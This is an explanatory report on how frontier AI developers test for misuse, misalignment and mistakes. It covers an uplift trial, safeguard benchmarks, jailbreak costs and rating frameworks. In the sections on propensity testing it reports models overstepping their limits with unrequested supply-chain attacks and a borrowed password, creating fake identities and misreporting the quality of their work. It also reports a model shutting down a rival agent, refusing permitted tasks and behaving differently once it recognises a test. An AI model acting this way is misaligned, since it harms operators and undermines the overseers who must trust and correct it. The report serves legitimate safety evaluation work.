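*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, which the paper describes as the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

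The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they use a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. The participants worked alone, with no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a short introduction to AI tools. The people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

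The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models made people less likely to succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

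Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, far higher than they observed. Because so few people succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that access to a model makes success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest reduction and no effect, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely for these models and users.

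Whether a result like this crosses a threshold depends on what the developer means by "significant" uplift, a word the Frontier Model Forum considers ambiguous. A developer with a threshold of a fivefold increase could reasonably treat the trial as reassuring, but the trial would not settle whether uplift had crossed a threshold of a 50% increase. Drafters should therefore choose the number before they see the data.

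Other results suggested a small benefit. People with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. But models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it.

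The main limitation is the age of the models. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released several newer generations, which may well make fewer errors in assembling DNA, but it is harder to guess how much they would help with the practical skills. Hong and colleagues caution that their result is not a worst-case estimate, since better tools or more practised users could get more out of the same models. On the other hand, the participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and those steps would hold back many real attackers.

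The trial took eight weeks, and the results came out almost six months after it ended. A developer that releases models every few months can't wait that long each time, so it has to rely on quicker tests and use occasional trials to check whether those tests are valid. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies whose models were tested, was one of the trial's two funders. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

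### Scoring safeguards with paired prompts

The trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it measured how much the models could help a novice without that protection. Safeguard tests cover the product with its protections on.

One example is *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a set of prompts published by the company Scale AI. It contains 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For example, one pair consists of a request for a laboratory protocol to make a nerve agent and a request for a protocol to make aspirin.

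Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, such as whether the response gives specific quantities or lists the necessary equipment. Three AI models judge the response, and the majority decides each question. A response that gets a yes on three out of four questions scores 75. The tested model's risk score is its average over all the harmful prompts, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. Lower is better for both scores.

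The pairing is necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect risk score and be useless. Results from June 2025, which are now of historical interest, show how the two scores can pull apart:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | Below 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models, but it refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly higher risk score and refused far fewer harmless prompts. A developer could make either model look better than it was by reporting only the risk score or only the refusal rate.

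Models with the same average risk score can pose different dangers. A score of 50 could mean that a model gives half an answer to every harmful prompt, or a full answer to half of them and nothing to the rest. The full answers are probably worse, since half a set of instructions may be no use to a novice. The questions also check whether details are present, but not whether they would work. The automatic judges agreed with human judges about 89% of the time, but Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their human testers lacked the specialist knowledge of real attackers.

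Each harmful prompt in FORTRESS is a single message, so the benchmark doesn't measure how models respond to someone who works towards a harmful goal over a long conversation. It also leaves out cyberattacks, because Knight and colleagues found it too hard to set objective limits for automatic scoring. Developers that test only in English assume that attackers will write in English too. A later extension, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), has 1,235 harmful tasks and compares English with Korean, and American settings with Korean ones.

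Anthropic's choices for Claude Fable 5 show why cyberattacks are hard to score. The company blocks the model from much ordinary security work, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. This work is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with whose permission, and Anthropic says it will keep blocking it until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. It also blocks many safer requests as what it calls a "safety margin", which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some of the refusals that FORTRESS would count against a model are therefore deliberate. The over-refusal score is still useful because it shows how much the margin hinders honest users.

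### Why a small failure rate can be a large risk

An average failure rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. Suppose safeguards fail on 0.5% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that an attacker fails 500 times in a row is 0.995 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 8%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

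With just 139 attempts, the attacker would have slightly better than even odds. To keep the risk over 500 attempts down to 5%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.01%, roughly a fiftieth of the original. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, a tester would have to see about 30,000 attempts without a failure. In a test of only 500 attempts, a model that fails 0.5% of the time would still show no failures about 8% of the time.

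Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If a safeguard always fails on the same few requests and never on any other, repeating a blocked request gains the attacker nothing. But attackers can learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of noticing and banning the attacker after each failed attempt. The attacker's overall chance of success then falls from 92% to about 20%, with no improvement to the filter. If the attacker can open five accounts one after another, it rises back to about 67%. Testing only refusals would miss both effects, so developers should also test how quickly their monitoring catches a persistent user and how easily that user can return.

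Some public tests now account for attackers who keep trying. The non-profit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it made 1,500 attempts on each of four leading models in July 2026. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those models above $14,200.

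Cost is a useful measure because a drafter can compare it with the budget of the assumed attacker. Even a teenager can afford $58, and $14,200 is a trivial sum for a state. FAR.AI also tests every model in the same way. Its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, much as Cohere does with its "bright line".

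FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, meaning that a model that fails is easy to break but one that passes isn't necessarily secure. If the attempts were independent, 1,500 failed attempts in a row would not rule out a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, and at that rate 500 more attempts of the same kind would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also use techniques outside FAR.AI's collection. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's attempts.

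An attacker can also move to another company's model. When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful answer that any of their 26 models gave to each prompt, the combined risk score was 89, higher than any single model's. No developer can fix this alone, and a developer that tests only its own safeguards may overestimate how much they protect the public. Those safeguards may still be useful if the developer's model can do things that weaker models can't.

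### Rating a jailbreak

Counting successful jailbreaks treats them all alike, although one may produce a rude poem and another a working cyberattack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework to grade those that get past protections against cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

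| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than tools the attacker could already get | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by a knowledgeable person | A novice can use it with little effort |
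| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other three can change the rating. A jailbreak that anyone could find and use for many purposes would still be rated low if it offered nothing beyond existing tools. This makes sense for a company deciding what to fix first, and the Forum uses the same idea of marginal risk to decide which harms to include in a framework.

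The draft measures gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic published a similar draft scale in July 2026 and illustrated this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else could find the flaw, a jailbreak that led a model to it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add nothing. However, a moving baseline raises the chance of the "risk creep" that the Forum has warned about.

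Anthropic's draft also separates two kinds of skill that the terms "novice" and "expert" tend to combine. Its capability score depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows about cyberattacks, while its score for ease of use depends on how much the attacker needs to know about prompting AI models. An attacker may have one skill without the other, so a threat model should specify both.

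On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower for capability than one that speeds up experts. But most cyber thresholds in company frameworks concern people with limited skill. A developer that doesn't check its ratings against its thresholds could therefore give a modest rating to a jailbreak that provides the help one of those thresholds describes.

These ratings are still a draft. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advises against relying on the draft before then.

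### When the user is honest

All of these tests assume that somebody wants to cause harm. In the example of the deleted orders table, they could show how well a company's agent resists an attacker who has taken over an employee's account, but not whether the agent would use someone else's password or misread an instruction when an honest engineer asks for help.

For harmless prompts, FORTRESS records only whether the model refuses. A model that answered the aspirin question with a protocol that caused a fire would still get a perfect over-refusal score. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI testing company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, separately measures how people could misuse a model's abilities, how well safeguards work, and how agents behave while carrying out tasks. The results can differ widely. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between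 AI Models*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to hijack with planted instructions, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in 62.8% of the tests for that behavior.

Developers can reply that tests for dangerous capabilities also cover accidents. A model that can't break into a well-defended network for a criminal can't break into one on its own initiative either. This argument is good when the score is low and testers have measured the model acting alone, as they do for the threshold on fully automated attacks. One test can then rule out that path to harm for both a malicious user and a misaligned model, provided the testers got the model's best performance. The argument is much weaker for studies such as the biology trial, which measured what people could do with a model's advice and showed little about what a model might do on its own.

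A high score on a misuse test doesn't show how often the model would attack without being asked, and filters meant to stop criminals wouldn't stop the model from attacking during a legitimate task. To prevent such attacks, the developer would need to know how the model behaves during legitimate tasks and restrict what it can access.

Many accidents also require no dangerous capability. Any useful coding agent can delete a table, and a low score on a hacking test doesn't make that less likely. A developer that relies on capability tests to cover accidents should therefore list which accidents a low score would rule out. The list would include an unprompted break-in at a well-defended company, but not the deleted orders table.

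## Testing for harm the model itself pursues

To test for misalignment, a tester gives a model a legitimate task and checks whether it does harm while doing it. A misuse test can start from an attacker's request, but a misalignment tester has to set up a situation in which the model could cause harm without being asked. The results are harder to interpret than a capability score, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

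### What the test needs

In the example of the borrowed password, a coding agent found an administrator's login and used it to delete a company's orders table. To learn how often a model does this, a tester could copy the company's servers into a closed environment and ask the agent to finish the software update. The test needs four things:

- An innocent request. If the tester asked the agent to break in, the result would show whether it could and whether it obeyed, but not what it does unprompted.
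- A long task. The agent has to work for long enough to find that the orders table blocks the update, because an agent that meets no obstacle has little reason to break a rule.
- A chance to overstep. The password is in a file that the agent will probably read, and the instructions forbid changes to live data without approval.
- A record of each action. The update looks the same whether an engineer approved the deletion or the agent helped itself to the password, so the tester has to read the agent's commands and, if possible, its written reasoning.

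Models don't act the same way every time, so the tester might repeat the task 200 times and count the runs in which the agent uses the password. The tester can also run a second version of the task with a clearer ban. If the agent stops using the password, the first result came at least partly from unclear instructions. If it continues, misalignment is the more likely explanation.

Capability tests can also provide this evidence if someone reads the records. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly prohibited and the model takes it to reach the task's goal. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Breaking the test's rules was a sign of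 misalignment, unlike the attacks themselves, which AISI had asked the models to carry out.

### Why developers started with ability

Early frontier AI frameworks concentrated on what models could do. OpenAI's first framework had one sentence on alignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In it, OpenAI asked for dependable evidence that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless told to. As late as October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's policy had come into force mainly to address serious misuse by people. OpenAI's newer levels for loss of control also describe abilities.

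There were good reasons to begin with tests of ability. A reliably low score rules out some harms whatever the model's tendencies. Ability is also easier to prove, because one successful attack shows that a model can attack, while any number of harmless runs leaves some doubt about whether it would. An agent that oversteps in 1% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent test runs without overstepping. A company that gave it 10,000 similar tasks a month would see about 100 violations.

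A model's tendencies also depend on the situation. An agent that follows a ban when it has plenty of time may break it near a deadline, so no single violation rate applies to every situation. Developers can make a capability test harder until the model fails, but they have no equally simple way to cover every situation in which a model might misbehave.

This argument for focusing on what models can do weakens as they improve. Once a model can do serious damage, its developer also needs to know whether it would do so and whether anything would stop it.

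### Google DeepMind's misalignment thresholds

Google DeepMind has gradually made what a model tends to do part of its release decisions. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, which means working out steps towards a goal. A model reaches Level 1 when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out serious damage to human control without extra protections. It reaches Level 2 when the company can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs.

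The company called these levels exploratory and intended them only as illustrations. It left misalignment off its main list of risk areas and set no conditions for accepting the risk from a model that reached either level. For Level 1, it suggested that an automatic monitor could read the model's reasoning in high-stakes internal uses. For Level 2, it said only that it was researching possible responses.

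Google DeepMind also added misalignment to version 3.0 through the thresholds for AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models able to accelerate this research might act without direction and would probably be used in the company's own development work. The company therefore extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of these models.

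Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaced the exploratory approach on 17 April 2026:

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the framework | Separate, exploratory section | Combined with risks from AI research |
| Misalignment thresholds | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | One Stealth and Situational Awareness level |
| Conditions for accepting the risk | None | Acceptable remaining risk, or a model very unlikely to have the necessary tendencies |
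| Internal use | Suggested monitoring of reasoning | Periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk uses |

The new threshold has almost the same wording as the old Level 1, so a model still reaches it through ability. Once a model has reached it, Google DeepMind can accept the risk if its protections reduce the danger enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have tendencies that would lead to significant harm. This condition applies to public release and to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security systems. The company must also consider the model's security adequate for release, for these internal uses and for further development.

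This is a clear improvement on having no conditions, but it leaves gaps. The new threshold belongs to a lower tier, for harm that is significant but not severe. The severe tier in this area has thresholds only for accelerating or automating AI research. A model that became much better at deceiving its operators, but no better at AI research, could therefore stay in the lower tier, where Google DeepMind doesn't require a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable). Version 3.1 also has no replacement for Level 2.

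The company also doesn't say how rarely a model must misbehave to count as "very unlikely" to have a dangerous tendency. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A framework could address part of this criticism by specifying which tests count as evidence of a dangerous tendency and what failure rate would block a release.

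### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The clearest recent example of a propensity test is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, for example by adding malicious code to a public project that other programs use.

AISI tested Astra before its public release. According to Transformer, the test re-created the events behind that summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, to see whether Astra would also hack and deceive people to solve a difficult cybersecurity task. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the test ran without internet access and that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI included targets outside the agreed scope in the simulation and recorded whether the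 model attacked them. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, so the results apply to the model without that protection.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive the developers of the targeted software.

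AISI then gave Astra clearer instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. This suggests that unclear instructions explain some of the original 29.2%. The attacks under the clearer instructions are stronger evidence of misalignment, because Astra had the information to recognise them as out of scope.

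Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while the two older models never asked. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is better than attacking without asking, but it also shows that the model recognised that the action might need approval. An agent should not be able to continue with a dangerous action until a person explicitly approves it.

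AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks, so the increase from one model to the next partly reflects ability. GPT-5.5's score of zero doesn't rule out failed attempts. AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unauthorised attack activities more often than the older models, which suggests that the tendency to attack increased too. Reporting attempts and completed attacks separately would make it easier to distinguish ability from tendency.

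A capability test that AISI reported in December shows how much more able Astra is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, on which AISI told models to gain administrative control of the research systems. The two tests differ in what they asked for and what they counted:

| | Zero Energy | Out-of-scope test |
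|---|---|---|
| Attack requested? | Yes | No |
| What AISI counted | Successful control of the target | Completed supply chain attacks outside the scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 29.2% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | 6.3% of runs |
| Main use | Estimating how much damage the model could do | Estimating how readily it attacks unprompted |

OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable picture of Astra's tendencies. Its safety overview says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. One piece of evidence is a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted independent findings that cast doubt on this picture, although the model's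 system card describes them.

Both sets of results could be accurate. A model can solve most coding tasks by permitted means, so good results on them are weak evidence of how it behaves in the rare cases where it can't. AISI deliberately chose one of those cases, so 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often Astra attacks in ordinary work. A framework needs tests of normal use to estimate how often problems arise, and tests like AISI's to find out what a model does when permitted means fail.

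### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating

Anthropic combines such evidence into an overall judgement. Its risk report of 14 August 2026, which covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The rating had been at its lowest level for some time. In 2025, Bowman and colleagues had judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe to be very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* based its argument about sabotage partly on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and alignment tests before release. The company claimed to have found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and only limited misalignment that depended on context. Such an argument weakens when models begin to seriously misbehave, even if nobody finds a hidden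 long-term goal.

Accounts differ somewhat on the reasons for the August change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes it to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Japanese outlet ITmedia gives more weight to the models' behavior in controlled tests, which used extreme conditions to bring out dangerous tendencies, and says cybersecurity evaluation results also contributed. The accounts may overlap, because some of Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations.

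According to ITmedia, Mythos 5 sometimes misled users or evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of a test environment. In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this behaviour, so a developer that plans to run many agents together should also test them together.

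Mythos 5 also sometimes refused or resisted tasks it was permitted to do, because it judged that they might cause harm. This makes the model less predictable for the people directing it, even though it may look like caution. A propensity test that counts only forbidden actions would score every refusal as a success.

A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic also worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier. Repairing the classifier is an obvious response to that failed safeguard against misuse, but there is no equally simple repair for a model's tendency to overstep. The commentary also reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research are saturated: models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Evidence about tendency and safeguards matters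 more when capability tests can no longer offer reassurance.

The new rating mainly shows that the estimated risk rose. Because "low" isn't a probability, outsiders can't tell how much it rose or how close it came to "moderate". Axios reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, still welcomed how much the company had disclosed, including alarming findings it could have withheld.

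### A score from 29 tasks

Anthropic's rating relies on expert judgement. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to calculate a comparable score from test results. They borrow an idea from theories of human crime, that harmful conduct requires a motive, the means to act and weak control. Their score has three factors:

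- Misaligned motive, which includes self-preservation, power-seeking and flattery
- Harm-enabling capability, which includes acting autonomously and carrying out cyberattacks
- Monitoring evasion, which is the ability to continue despite oversight

They divide these factors into 13 narrower aspects and measure them with 29 tasks, most of them from existing benchmarks. They then multiply the three factor scores. Multiplying matters because loss of control, on this theory, needs all three factors at once. Suppose one model scores 0.8 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for evasion, while another scores 0.5 on each:

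- First model: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072
- Second model: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The first model has the higher average, but the second gets the higher risk score because it isn't strong on any point of safety. These figures are invented.

To test whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues built 20 longer scenarios, each a contained simulation with 20 test cases. A model counts as failing only if it completes a harmful objective and another model, GPT-4.1, doesn't detect it. The researchers compared the scores of 13 models with their failure rates.

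Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the correlation is about 0.71, so the score accounts for roughly 71% of the variation in failure rate between models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, by a standard approximation. Five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are probably not independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

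The correlation for individual models in individual scenarios was 0.57, so the score accounts for about 32% of the variation. The score is therefore better at ranking models overall than at predicting what one model will do in one situation. Part of the difference is due to chance, because each scenario has only 20 cases. If a model's true failure rate were 30%, its measured rate would typically be off by about ten percentage points.

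The score was also shown to predict failures only in other simulations, which the researchers built from the same 13 aspects as the score. A model that seeks power in a short test may well do so in a longer one, but that doesn't show how often it would do so in a real company. The most recent models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are older than GPT-6 Astra.

The individual factors may be more useful to a developer than the total, because the total doesn't show which weakness to address. Huang and colleagues found that capability alone could not explain the differences in risk, and that models of similar ability differed in how well they escaped oversight. For some Qwen models, switching on extended reasoning raised both capability and misaligned motives. The researchers also reduced failures by targeting the weaknesses they identified, retraining models to address motive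 and adding an outside monitor to address evasion.

### Testing before release

Testing just before public release comes too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

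For Astra, this meant monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI says the monitors examine the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts high-risk activity. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports tighter limits on network access and permissions across the company's research systems.

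After concluding that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI said the model could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both risks during development as well as before deployment. Google DeepMind, by contrast, doesn't apply its condition on protections and tendencies to further development, so it can continue training a model that reaches its misalignment threshold as long as it considers the model's security adequate.

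OpenAI's November post on managing frontier risk describes separate reviews for research, internal use and public release. This makes sense because the model has access to different things at each stage. In research, a reviewer needs to know whether an agent could escape its test environment. In internal use, employees may give the agent access to valuable code and servers, so its behaviour on long, legitimate tasks matters more. Public release opens the model to strangers, some of them malicious, so the reviewer also needs evidence from misuse tests.

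A developer should repeat propensity tests at each stage, because further training can change a model's tendencies and new permissions can give it more chances to overstep. A developer may also stop a release because of the results. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about the kind of behaviour that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

Early testing has its own risks because testers must run a model whose tendencies they don't yet know. During AISI's cyber testing in July 2026, agents took 19 actions beyond the permitted scope across 10 of 122 runs. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. Propensity tests therefore need strong containment even when the task seems harmless.

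### When a model recognises a test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra result. Astra may have noticed signs that its environment was simulated and behaved differently. This could bias the figure in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it concludes that an attack can't hurt anyone. Punto Informatico reports that Astra sometimes justified its actions by saying that the attack wasn't dangerous or wasn't forbidden. Saying that the attack wasn't dangerous would fit a belief that it was simulated, but a model could also say this during a real attack.

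AISI considers it possible that Astra could attempt this behaviour outside a simulation, based on its review of the test records and on earlier incidents. This cautious conclusion is reasonable, because real incidents show that models can overstep outside simulations, but those incidents can't confirm the 29.2% rate.

Recognising more tests can also make a model look safer than its predecessor when its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Suppose two models each overstep in 10% of real tasks, and always behave well when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises half of its tests, it will overstep in 5% of tests overall. If the newer one recognises 90%, it will overstep in only 1%. The measured rate falls by four fifths, but the risk to users is the same.

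Hiding a test from a model is difficult because the test environment can accidentally reveal a lot. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment didn't show that the agent behaved differently as a result.

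A developer can also train a model to do well on known tests without changing the tendency those tests are meant to detect. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, raised this concern when OpenAI reported that some kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to about zero in Astra. According to Transformer, he thought this looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI fixing specific problems but leaving the underlying drives in place. AISI's result is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't prove it, because Astra could have improved in most situations and become worse in one.

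*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that behavioural tests can't provide strong evidence against scheming, since a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. This objection is strongest for a model that deliberately waits for a good opportunity. It is weaker for habits such as borrowing passwords, because a model is likely to repeat them and testers can therefore find them with enough realistic tasks.

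Testers can make their tasks more realistic by basing them on real work, as OpenAI did with its Codex simulation, or on past incidents, as AISI did. They can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and report those runs separately. AISI believes its methods could scale up considerably, but says that finding failures not seen in earlier models remains an urgent, open problem.

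Until testers can find such failures reliably, a good result on a propensity test is a weak reason to give an agent more access. AISI suggests that preventing harm may also require isolated environments and monitoring, although these may become less reliable as models improve. Some limits on access don't depend on predicting the model's behaviour. If the company in the example had kept the administrator's password out of every file the agent could read, its orders table would have been safe from that shortcut.

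## Testing for mistakes in ordinary use

When the coding agent misread "the old orders table", it made an ordinary mistake, with no attacker to stop or forbidden shortcut to detect. Developers leave most testing for such mistakes to product teams and customers. This works reasonably well for small, independent errors, but less well when thousands of companies use the same model in settings its testers never tried.

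### The argument for ordinary engineering

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes to standard safety engineering because mistakes involve no adversary. Measured error rates therefore stay accurate for longer, and fixes usually last. Shah and colleagues expect testing, verification and redundancy to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones.

These methods could have protected the orders table. Testers could have given the agent hundreds of vaguely worded requests and counted how often it chose the wrong table. A verification program could have paused the deletion after finding that another department had read the table that week, and a backup would have limited the damage.

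The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks are meant for severe risks that conventional risk management may not handle adequately. By this reasoning, a framework should cover a mistake only if ordinary methods may not be enough to manage it.

Ordinary testing methods depend on knowing the conditions in which a system will work. A lift has a fixed shaft and a maximum load, so engineers can test it in nearly all the conditions it will face. But an AI agent may receive any request, in any company, and work with files its developer has never seen. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change in the deployment environment can significantly alter a model's risks even if its abilities stay the same. An error rate measured in one company's systems may therefore be wrong for another's.

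A different weakness of redundancy is that copies of a model share its faults, so a copy is likely to catch fewer of its errors than an independent reviewer would. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer checks each action before it takes effect. If the reviewer independently misses 1 error in 100, only 1 task in 100,000 goes wrong. But if the reviewer is another copy of the same model, working from the same files, it may well misread "old" in the same way. If it misses 60% of the errors, 6 tasks in 10,000 go wrong, sixty times as many.

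Mistakes also differ in whether they can be reversed. Operators can restore a deleted table from a backup, but they can't take back a wrong dose that a patient has already received. An irreversible action has to be checked before it happens, and the check has to be fast enough that operators don't switch it off.

Safety engineering may still be the right tool, since airlines and power companies have long used it against rare, severe and shared faults. But in those industries the results are binding, and an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. Shah and colleagues' argument is a good reason to test for mistakes with ordinary methods, but it doesn't justify leaving the results out of the decision to release a model.

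### A category with no tests

The clearest case of a developer naming mistakes as a severe risk but not measuring them comes from China. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers four categories of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. Its project page defines accident risks as those arising from "operational failures, model misjudgments, or improper human operation" of AI in safety-critical infrastructure, where a single failure can set off a catastrophic cascade.

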